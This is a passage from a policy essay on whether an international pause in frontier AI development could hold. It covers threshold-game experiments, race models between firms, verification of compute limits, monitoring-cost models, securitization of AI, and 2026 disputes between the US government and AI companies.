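| Threshold of 150 chips, loss between €10 and €20 | 156 chips | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold between 100 and 200 chips, loss of €15 | 77 chips | 0 of 10 |
| Threshold between 100 and 200 chips, loss between €10 and €20 | 80 chips | 0 of 10 |

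The incentives explain the collapse. If the group needs exactly 150 chips and the others have given 135, the last player can prevent a €15 loss by spending €6. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip above 100 lowers the chance of the loss by only one percentage point. The player who buys that chip gains €0.15 from the lower risk, plus the €0.05 payment, but spends €1.

When players knew both the threshold and the loss, 98% gave at least what they had pledged, but when they knew only the loss, contributions fell and 82% gave less than they had pledged.

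Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then looked for the point where cooperation breaks down. Their theory predicted that groups would cooperate if the range of possible thresholds was no wider than 15.8 chips. With a range of 145 to 155, four of ten groups guaranteed that they would avoid the loss, and each of the other six had at least a 30% chance of avoiding it. With a range of 140 to 160, all ten groups failed.

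A warning that arrives partway through helps less than these results suggest. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, a warning that narrowed the threshold's possible range to within 30% of its expected value didn't keep cooperation from failing. Narrowing it to within 10% helped, but not reliably.

For an early AI pause this is discouraging, because the range of plausible danger points is enormous. Governments might endorse a cautious goal, promise less than it requires, and then do less than they promised. More evidence about how bad a catastrophe would be might not change this, since players coped perfectly well with uncertainty about the size of the loss. They needed to know where the threshold was. (All of them knew that the loss was real, though, whereas many politicians doubt that advanced AI would cause a catastrophe at all.)

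The experiments don't show that early pauses must fail, because the players had no way to punish anyone who gave too little. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that countries need enforcement when a threshold is uncertain, and they point to the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. *V* is also smaller early on, so a defector has less to gain and a modest penalty might be enough. Negotiators could set their own limit well below any likely danger point, such as a cap on the computing power used for training. They would still need penalties, because going slightly over such a limit would add very little risk.

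### Companies and states

Two companies might restrain themselves without a government forcing them to. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that care only about profit. Each can develop AI at any speed from 0 to 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed *g* below 1. When the leading model is ahead of safety research, a disaster can happen at any moment and end both firms' profits. Each firm's profit rises at rate α with its own progress and falls at rate β with its rival's.

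The result depends on the rate at which disasters would strike during a race. If that rate is below (1 − *g*) × (α − β), the firms can't sustain a slowdown. If it is above (1 − *g*) × α, a permanent race is unstable, because a firm would gain by slowing down briefly even if its rival never did. Between the two limits, the firms can sustain either a race or a slowdown, much as in a stag hunt.

With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. If safety research speeds up, raising *g* to 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research therefore makes restraint easier, because a firm that waits for it gives up less growth. But if the firms are tied and already far ahead of safety research, they may keep racing, since a pause would take a long time and their existing models would remain dangerous throughout. A late pause is therefore likely to be difficult even when companies take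 the danger seriously.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden progress makes a slowdown harder to sustain at intermediate levels of risk, because a firm can build a lasting lead before its rival notices. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, more information made things worse. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model need information because, unlike those in the earlier model, they can slow down on condition that their rival does too, and they have to check that it has. Openness is therefore most useful when there is an agreement to monitor, and it is very important that monitors can spot violations quickly.

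Companies and governments would weigh a catastrophe differently. A company can lose only what it has. Most of the damage from a global disaster would fall on other people, so the company's *L* is too small from society's point of view. A government has reason to count the losses of all its citizens, though perhaps not those of foreigners. But its leaders may face an election within four years, which could lead them to give a distant catastrophe less weight than a visible defeat by a rival.

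The larger difference between companies and countries is enforcement. Suppose a company that breaks a pause gains 20 but loses 10 from the added risk. An expected fine of more than 10 would make breaking the pause a net loss, and a government can impose such a fine on every company in its territory. No authority can do the same to a powerful state. Other states can only threaten to restrict trade or resume development themselves, and a threat to resume deters a defector only if those states could still catch up.

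## Verification and the time left to answer a secret advance

A government can threaten to resume development only if it would discover a rival's cheating early enough to respond. Its response window runs from the start of a secret advance to when that advance becomes decisive. How long a pause can last therefore depends on how quickly inspectors would notice cheating and whether the window remains long enough for the government to respond.

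### What inspectors would have to check

Most proposals for an international pause limit the computing power used to train a model. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set an outright limit on training. The highest of these limits is a thousand times the lowest. To enforce any of them, inspectors would have to track new chips, monitor known chips and find unknown ones.

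New chips are probably the easiest to track. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. If tracking failed, governments could stop production at a handful of plants.

Inspectors could watch declared data centres with cameras, power meters and network monitors. If they still couldn't tell permitted work from forbidden training, the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require the owner to switch the chips off. Switching them off is reliable, but it also stops the owner from selling access to existing models, which makes the pause much more expensive.

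Hidden chips are the hardest part of verification. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch had located the data centres housing only about 15% of all the chips, though it looked only for large sites. Much of the remainder is probably traceable, but Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million chips could still be unaccounted for.

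Satellites can find a data centre with about 10,000 H100-class chips because it draws around 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size. A data centre with 1,000 chips uses the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. In the single test behind the 10,000 figure, a program that classified satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but these results assume that nobody is trying to hide the data centres, and a determined state might conceal 10,000 chips or more.

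Inspectors would also have to check research, because a limit on computing power works only while dangerous models need more than it allows. Barnett suggests interviewing AI researchers regularly, and notes that few people can advance the frontier, so others might notice if they disappeared into a secret programme. But a state may refuse to open its classified research sites even if they contain nothing forbidden. Interviews will also reveal much less once AI does most of the research.

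### How ready the methods are

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI work. Methods that rely on people are close to ready, while those that rely on equipment still need research and adversarial testing.

| Method | What it could reveal | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | A record of what each chip has run | Some versions are common, but a hostile state could probably defeat them |
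| Taps on network cables | Whether the data passing between chips matches the declared work | Designs and small pilots |
| Power meters and other sensors | Whether declared work accounts for all the computing | Laboratory measurements |
| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that staff know about | Nearly ready, but useless if everyone involved is loyal |
| Staff interviews | Inconsistencies between accounts | Nearly ready, but some people lie well |
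| National intelligence | Hidden sites and programmes | In use, but outsiders can't easily check the findings |

The 2026 verification pilots are tiny compared with a frontier data centre. Amodo, an engineering firm, says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a system on one rack of chips. The system records network traffic and repeats some of the work to check the results. Another firm, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team attacks the monitoring equipment and publishes its findings, including the failures. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements from only one type of chip.

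Some verification equipment could be ready soon. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) designed a device that takes a digital fingerprint of everything entering or leaving a data centre. An auditor could later demand the original data and check it against the fingerprint, so the operator couldn't easily smuggle out the results of undeclared work. They think a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months. A network of devices that both Washington and Beijing trust would take much longer. In August the think tank IFP was still recommending that the United States build its first shared test sites and a fully verifiable data centre.

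AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that governments could verify a slowdown now by putting inspectors inside the leading labs, giving them read-only access to messages, code and computing logs, and letting them question staff. AI companies already keep detailed records of this kind for their own purposes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also suggests that verification could work even at short notice, given enough political will and some cooperation from the states under inspection.

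Inspectors of this kind would probably catch a forbidden training run at a lab that had let them in, but they could do little about a site that nobody had declared. AI Frontiers relies on counting chips and comparing the totals to deal with undeclared sites. A million missing chips would be a serious gap in the count, even if small, harmless owners turned out to have most of them.

### Why inspection can endanger a state

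Governments may also refuse inspections that would work. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control. In their model, one state could secretly build weapons, and another needs enough access to have a good chance of catching it. But the same access may reveal where the first state is weak, and if the second state learns too much, it will do better by attacking or building up its own forces than by keeping the agreement. A deal is possible only if some level of access is enough to deter cheating without revealing that much.

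In the model, states could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat, if inspectors could learn only whether a state was complying. This is a problem for the argument that late pauses fail because AI becomes more valuable. Greater value increases the need for inspection, but it prevents an agreement only if inspection is dangerous, expensive or too slow.

Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in three arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's military build-up over two centuries. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. So the inspections never reassured the United States, which invaded in 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, and France wouldn't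 accept limits on armies without inspections. The great powers agreed to limit large warships, which spies could count. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places AI data centres somewhere between missile silos, which are easy to recognise, and fermenters, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A big cluster of chips is conspicuous, but it may serve both ordinary customers and an intelligence agency. Someone checking its training runs could learn how fast a country can mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are. Better AI would help inspectors spot violations, but it would also let them extract more secrets from the records they had collected, including old ones.

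AI Frontiers replies that there is little secrecy left to protect, because researchers move between labs and talk, and a capable state can bribe insiders or hack the labs. This argument is fairly persuasive for commercial secrets but much less so for military data centres, which a government might refuse to open to inspectors even during a pause it supported.

How much access a government will accept is a political decision. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that neither number came from a seismologist. The treaty the two countries signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

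### A leader, a follower and a growing stock of chips

Coe and Vaynman treat the cost of running inspections as negligible. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan, includes that cost but leaves out what inspectors might learn, which Coe and Vaynman include. Gan's scenario comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind a proposed pause called Plan A. It begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, so the paper models a late pause.

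One country leads and another follows, six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning that it picks up knowledge from the leader. Each month diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap between them:

follower's monthly progress = *a* + δ × *G*

Here *a* is what the follower achieves by its own research, *G* is the gap, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month.

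Suppose the gap is 100 units. A follower that is six months behind and keeping pace must cover about 16.7 units a month. Let 3.4 of those come from its own research and 13.3 from diffusion. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy. By the time the gap has halved, diffusion supplies only 6.6 units a month and total progress has fallen to about 10. Just before the follower draws level, it is advancing at only 3.4. The time it needs is

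*T* = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*)

which comes to 12 months here, twice the original lead. The 12 months isn't a discovery, though. Gan took both the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, then calculated how much diffusion they implied. In the full model, where research speeds up over time, diffusion provides 81% of the follower's initial progress.

Now suppose both countries honor the pause. The gap between them stays the same, but they keep buying chips for their customers, and their computing power doubles every six months. In the model, computing power must quadruple for research capacity to double, so research capacity doubles once a year. A follower that starts cheating at month 24 begins at the same point as one that cheated on the first day, but with four times the research capacity. It catches up with the halted leader in 5.74 months instead of 12.

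The agreement has become less stable, although nobody has broken it. An observer comparing the two countries' best models would see no change.

### When monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth

A shorter response window requires more intensive monitoring. To find when this becomes too expensive, Gan uses the payoffs from the prisoner's dilemma described earlier. Pausing together is worth 2.5 to each country, racing together is worth 1.0, and getting away with cheating is worth 3.2. If monitors catch a cheating country in time, its rival resumes development and both race.

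A country with a chance *c* of being caught in time can expect 3.2 − 2.2*c* from cheating. It keeps the pause if this is no more than 2.5, so *c* must be at least 32%. The chance depends on the length of the window, *w*, and on the intensity of monitoring, *m*, which is the rate at which monitors would detect an ongoing violation, per month:

*c* = 1 − e^(−*mw*)

With a 12-month window, *m* has to be about 0.032. At that rate, monitors would take an average of 31 months to notice a violation, but they would have a 32% chance of noticing it within the first 12. Halving the window would require doubling *m*.

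Monitoring at intensity *m* lowers each country's payoff by 27 × *m*. Pausing rather than racing raises it by 1.5, so each country will accept an *m* of at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056. At that intensity, monitors need a window of at least 6.89 months to have a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time. The follower's window shrinks to this length at month 18.9.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (*m*) | Value of pausing, after paying for monitoring |
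|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

At month 24, enough monitoring would still deter cheating, but a country that paid for it would have a payoff of 0.70, compared with 1.0 from racing.

A 32% chance of detection removes the incentive to cheat for a government that thinks exactly as the model assumes, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. Even if both countries spent their whole gain from the pause on monitoring, at the start they would have only a 49% chance of catching a violation in time. Defence officials would probably demand a much higher chance.

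### What shortens or lengthens the agreement

The result depends heavily on the price of monitoring and on how alike the two countries are.

| Change to the example | Last month in which both countries would accept the agreement |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs one month to restart after a finding | 14.8 |
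| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both do the same amount of safety research, with verification | 25.5 |
| The leader would end a race with 55% of the control at stake, not 50% | 10.8 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

Doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the first day, because deterrence would need a window of almost 14 months and the follower has only 12. If the cost is halved, the agreement holds until month 31.8, when the time left in the planned 36-month pause is less than the follower would need to catch up.

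Gan assumes that requiring the follower to match the leader's safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe during the pause from 10% to 6.8%. The pause is then worth slightly more to both countries, so cheating is less tempting and they will pay more for monitoring. The shortest workable window falls to 5.44 months, and the agreement lasts until month 25.5.

A follower with the leader's computing power catches up in 4.4 months even if it copies nothing, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. If monitoring cost half as much, the countries would need a window of only 3.45 months, so a pause could at least begin. If they also had equally capable models, a country that cheated would take the lead at once, and the outcome would depend on how big a lead is decisive. If a six-month lead is enough, the two never agree at the original monitoring cost, but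 if it takes 12 months, they can cooperate until month 12.4.

Some nuclear agreements relied on the two sides being roughly equal. But in this model, equality makes an agreement harder to keep, because a large lead gives the leader time to respond to a secret advance.

### How far to trust the dates

The dates in these tables aren't forecasts, because the payoffs and monitoring cost are invented and the figures for AI progress come from one group's scenario. Small changes to these inputs change the results a lot. When Gan replaces the assumed risks with the scenario's own, a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. The leader would at first rather let its rival cheat than restart the race, so its threat to respond isn't credible. Safety research during the pause makes a race more survivable, and the threat becomes credible after about six months. The agreement works only between months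 6.1 and 10.4. If racing carries a 28% risk instead, the pause is worth so little that cooperation ends almost immediately.

Another assumption in the model is that a follower wins once it overtakes the halted leader. Yet in Gan's simulation, a leader that restarted after the full 36 months would still reach the most advanced stage first. Cheating would be decisive only if the follower could do something important with its temporary lead.

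The model leaves out the security risks of inspection, which probably makes agreements look more durable than they are. A government may refuse access long before it runs out of money for monitoring. Inspectors might also pass on what they learned about the leader's methods, which would speed up diffusion and shorten the window further. False alarms, which the model also excludes, could end an agreement that both sides were keeping.

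Another simplification, which works in the opposite direction, is that the secret programme runs at the follower's full ordinary strength. If inspectors watched nine-tenths of the follower's chips, it would have to cheat with the rest, and by the simpler formula above its research would run at about a third of its normal speed. Catching up would then take almost 20 months rather than 12. Monitoring can therefore lengthen the response window as well as raise the chance of detection within it.

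The general mechanism seems sounder than the dates. If chips keep accumulating while the paused models stay the same, a later violation will succeed faster. Governments could prevent this by also halting the growth in computing power, and two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include caps on chip production. But a cap would hurt chipmakers and cloud companies that a halt to training alone might not hurt much, so the pause would face more opposition.

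### Why verification has to come first

Better algorithms make hidden work harder to find. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a model requires 100,000 chips to train today, a developer could train its equal with 10,000 chips in a little over two years at the slow rate, or in less than seven months at the fast rate. Below about 10,000 chips, satellites can no longer reliably detect a data centre. A ban on research would slow the decline in computing needs, but it would be much harder for inspectors to check than a ban on large data centres.

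Anthropic warns that earlier verification regimes took decades to build and that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" (quoted in Goldstein, 2026, *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*). According to Daley, a group of scientific experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later became part of the nuclear test ban's monitoring system. If governments began developing verification for AI only when AI was about to take over most AI research, and needed even five years, a quarter of that time, they would have to negotiate a late pause without the means to check it.

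The parts of verification that take longest to put in place are therefore the most urgent. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists several, including chips with built-in monitoring, data centres that both sides trust, a record of existing chips and better protection against the theft of models. Delay also creates a problem that more money can't easily fix. Barnett warns that states expecting a ban could stockpile chips, and a registry set up after they had done so would be incomplete from the start.

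None of this has to wait for a treaty. The nuclear experts did their work before governments had agreed on a test ban, and in November *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), written by a group that includes Chinese researchers, explored how far the two countries could cooperate on verification. Governments could also start with lab inspectors and a rough count of chips, then introduce better equipment during the pause. In Gan's example, they would have about a year and a half to make monitoring cheaper, if they could afford the first version.

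## What changes when AI becomes a matter of national security

A government might open its data centres to inspectors while it sees AI as an industry, but refuse once it sees AI as a source of military power. The same change can also let it stop a company within hours, using powers that few people would accept in ordinary regulation.

Political scientists call this change securitization. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde explain that a speaker, usually someone with authority, presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something people value, such as a state or an economy. If the audience whose consent matters accepts the claim, the government can take exceptional measures. Critical Legal Thinking's *Securitization (Copenhagen School)* (2025) notes that these measures can escape the control of the legal and political system.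 Dramatic speeches aren't enough to bring this about. E-International Relations' *A Well-Intentioned Curse?* recounts that UN Secretary-General António Guterres has spoken of a "collective suicide pact" on climate change while complaining that governments still do too little.

Armies have bought AI much as they buy trucks and weather forecasts, without declaring it a matter of survival. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) warned that systems such as the US military's Project Maven chose targets faster than people could check them. In the war on Iran that began on February 28, 2026, Palantir's Maven system helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). That averages about one every 86 seconds, though many teams may have worked in parallel.

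One of the strikes killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The system reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, said in June that a human makes the final decision but that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played. The Pentagon had not released its findings as of late November. Armed forces that use AI in strikes have a reason to want the next model, whether or not anyone has securitized AI.

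### A rival or the technology as the threat

In *Existential Security*, the political scientist Nathan Sears (2020) proposed that security policy should protect humankind from dangers of human origin that could end civilisation or the species. This would depend partly on mutual restraint, whereas national security protects one state, often from other states. A tribute to him, *Nathan Sears*, lists artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work, among these dangers.

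For AI, the choice of what to protect can reverse the policy. The natural emergency measure is to build faster if the danger is that a rival may build better AI than the United States, but to stop if AI itself endangers humanity. People on both sides can cite the same evidence. If a model can find weaknesses in encryption, some will argue for getting such a model before China does, and others will argue against building one at all.

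Fear of a rival has much more influence in Washington. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that in 2024 a congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, and quote President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They don't think China is yet set on racing to superintelligence, so an American effort to get there first could provoke China into racing.

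Appeals to the survival of humanity have a poor record. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, conclude that none of the many attempts to securitize nuclear weapons or climate change on behalf of everyone has succeeded. In the nuclear case, Lewis-Jones (2025) suggests one reason is that the strategic culture of rival great powers supplied arguments for deterrence and obscured the alternative. Uchaev and Kvartalnov's standard of success is demanding, however, and governments did accept narrower nuclear limits. An appeal to humanity could also be abused, since whoever enforced a worldwide halt would hold a great deal of power. Hobson and Corry (2023) raise this worry in the subtitle of *Existential security*, questioning whether Sears's policy would safeguard humanity or globalise power.

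### Could the leader in AI dominate everyone else?

Fear of a rival's AI is strongest among people who expect it to give a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all others. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct the reasoning before criticising it. It can be set out in four premises:

1. AI will be able to do most or all work, including research, and its owner can run many copies at once.
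2. The first state to control such AI will pull far ahead of the others in technology and wealth.
3. It can turn that lead into military superiority.
4. The superiority will be great enough to overcome every rival, including those with nuclear weapons, before any of them catches up.

The first premise is much easier to accept now that AI writes most of the code at the major AI companies. The second requires a large enough lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a country with very advanced AI might dominate a rival that has only today's models, yet fail to dominate one whose AI is only slightly behind its own. Followers can stay close by training on the outputs of the leader's model or by stealing the model itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rate AI companies' security in 2025 at level two or three on a five-level scale, where only the top level would stop the best-resourced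 states.

Supporters of the argument could reasonably reply that a short lead in time can become a large lead in capability if progress speeds up. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, a country six months ahead has models with time horizons about three times as long as its rival's. If AI research accelerated until the horizon doubled every month, the same six months would be a 64-fold lead. Time horizons don't measure military power, but this compounding is why people who expect recursive self-improvement worry about leads that would otherwise look harmless.

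The main difficulty for the third premise is deployment. Someone has to manufacture the weapons an AI designs, and military strength may depend on very large numbers of things like drones. New ideas also have to go through procurement, which is slow.

The fourth premise is the most doubtful. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence. A nuclear state doesn't need to match the leading country's AI if it can still destroy that country's cities. But *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that deterrent forces change very slowly. The United States began building its newest class of missile submarine in 2020 and expects to finish the first in 2031, so it might be unable to fix a weakness as quickly as an enemy's AI found one. The enemy would also need time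 to build whatever it needed to exploit the weakness, unless software alone were enough.

All four premises have to hold. Someone who thought each was 70% likely, and independent of the others, would give the conclusion only a 24% chance. But a defence ministry could easily regard a 24% chance of permanent subjugation as intolerable. Unless doubts about decisive strategic advantage are very strong, they may therefore do little to weaken the temptation to race.

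### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon used Claude widely in early 2026, including on classified networks, according to Nextgov's *Trump directs government to ‘immediately cease’ using Anthropic technology* (2026). Anthropic's terms barred its use for mass domestic surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Taft's *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products*, a law firm's summary, reports the Pentagon's position that it must be free to use any technology it acquires for any lawful purpose.

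Fortune (2026) reported that on February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the military six months to phase them out. The war with Iran began the next day. In March, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk".

The courts have split. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation 2–1. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

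In this dispute, the supposed threat was a supplier that wanted a say in how the military used its product, rather than a foreign rival or AI out of control. Anthropic lost government business because of the designation but could keep training models. The designation could still discourage restraint. If the power to restrict a model counts as a security risk, a company that withheld an upgrade on safety grounds might expect similar treatment.

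### The order of June 12

On June 12, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Amodei ordering the company to suspend exports of Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5. Reuters saw the letter, and Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026) reports the stated fear that Chinese or Russian intelligence services might use the models. The order covered foreign nationals "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic shut off both models for all customers, which it said was the only way to comply.

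The government acted quickly. A source told Axios that officials called Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to pull the models or face licensing restrictions, although the company had already completed pre-release testing with the government (Daily Sabah, *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models*). That anonymous source is the only evidence for the deadline, but a US official confirmed the letter.

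Anthropic complied with the order but objected to it. In a statement reported in Washington Examiner's *Anthropic blocks most advanced AI models after US bars foreign use*, the company attributed the order to a "narrow potential jailbreak", a way around the models' safeguards. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt all new releases by frontier developers. The News' *US order cutting access to Anthropic’s AI models sparks criticism* (2026) reports that both supporters and opponents of AI regulation criticised the order. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reports that others feared it would slow the repair of security flaws and make companies less willing to submit models for voluntary testing.

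The episode is only partly encouraging as evidence that the United States could impose a pause. The executive branch took a leading commercial product off the market in an afternoon, without a vote in Congress, but the order did not restrict the training of successor models. By July the UK AI Security Institute was testing Mythos 5, and in November Anthropic released Fable 5.2.

### The NSA's request

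The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and eavesdrops for the US government, came closer to asking for a pause. Over the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the administration asked them to pause this work, partly because it feared China would steal it. The arrangement stayed secret for months.

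VandeHei couldn't establish whether every company complied. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* cites Reuters' sources as saying that all three did, and that Anthropic has held off since October and Google since November. The NSA is now considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and give the agency a first look at significant findings. Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement on December 5 that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They added that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and didn't affect newer encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers.

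If Reuters' sources are right, three fierce competitors stopped a promising line of research because a government agency asked them to. They had unusual reasons to agree, since none of them sells code-breaking and a published breakthrough could have damaged their own systems. OpenAI's Sam Altman called encryption "a little bit of special case" and said the government was right to decide who sees such work. He might not say the same about training the next general-purpose model, which is most of his business.

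The main objection to the cryptography pause is the usual one to pausing alone. Security expert Christopher Soghoian argues that foreign companies can do the same research and that nobody can monopolise a mathematical discovery. He is quoted in 杨's *消息称美国国家安全局拟对 AI 密码学研究实施大范围限制* (2026), a Chinese account of the Reuters story, which also gives an estimate that Chinese models trail American ones by 90 days. Anthropic had by then paused for nearly two months, which is about two-thirds of the American lead if the estimate is accurate and applies to code-breaking.

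The NSA treated an AI capability as dangerous in itself, a fear that could support a wider halt. But it also feared theft by China, and the "first look" rule would give the agency's own code-breakers access first, so a state that wants to control a capability may still want to have it.

### More power to stop companies, less wish to stop

Treating AI as strategic therefore both helps and hinders a pause. It makes a quick domestic halt easier because officials can act in secret or by letter, and companies find it harder to refuse a national security request than to fight a bill. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, which he compares to "a secret regulatory regime".

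Governments are less likely to want to stop when AI is a matter of national security, because they have more to gain from racing. A government can also halt private companies and continue the work itself, through contractors or in classified facilities. What looked like a pause to Americans might then look to Chinese intelligence like a military programme with fewer outside observers.

Secrecy adds to the problem of weak evidence. The cryptography findings were among the most concrete signs of AI's power in 2026, but legislators and voters couldn't react to them while the companies and the government kept them secret. But intelligence officials can see test results that Congress can't, and VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the top models properly. Trump has put his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a "Super Intelligence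 Task Force". If Clayton's analysts concluded that the models themselves were the danger, they might persuade Trump, though opinion polls wouldn't.

The clearest sign that they had done so would be an order to stop AI work the government wanted for itself. The reported measures of 2026 restrict what companies may sell, publish or investigate, but do not limit the government's own plans for AI.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

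Some strategists hope that fear of a rival could produce restraint without any agreement. In nuclear deterrence, a state holds back because it expects retaliation. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses this as a threshold. A first strike pays only if the prize is worth more than

(*I* + (1 − π) × *D*) / π

where *I* is the cost of attacking, *D* is the damage from retaliation and π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy completely. With *I* at 10 and *D* at 1,000, the prize must exceed 9,100 if π is 10%, but only about 122 if π is 90%. A nuclear power that can reliably strike back can therefore afford to wait. In the paper's model of an AI race, the loser can't. If the leader succeeds, it dominates everyone, and if it loses control of its AI, the follower shares the ruin.

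Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose making the threat earlier, while the dangerous AI is still being developed. They reject voluntary moratoria and describe a regime called "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive bid for sole dominance of AI. Wildeford and Delaney summarize the reasoning in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. On this reasoning, superintelligence would let one state dominate others. China would rather risk war than be dominated, and the United States would rather limit its AI than risk war with China. Both would therefore hold back without having to trust each other.

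Wildeford and Delaney doubt that this would work. Everyone can recognise a nuclear launch, but AI improves gradually, so a rival may never find the moment that justifies an attack. Some projects may be hidden, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states can't reliably observe each other's progress, which the scheme requires. Sabotage might also cause only a short delay, because a state can rebuild what it loses. The threat may not be believable either, because the United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders could decide that sabotage was riskier than American dominance. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants superintelligence stopped, reaches similar conclusions about both the red lines and the threats.

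A defender of the proposal, replying to Wildeford and Delaney, suggested fully automated AI research by thousands of AIs as a clear red line. The defender expected such a project to take months and be visible. But AI is taking over research gradually, and a foreign intelligence service would struggle to tell when it had gone from mostly to fully automated. The red line also falls at the point where a late pause would begin, when a rival has the least time to act.

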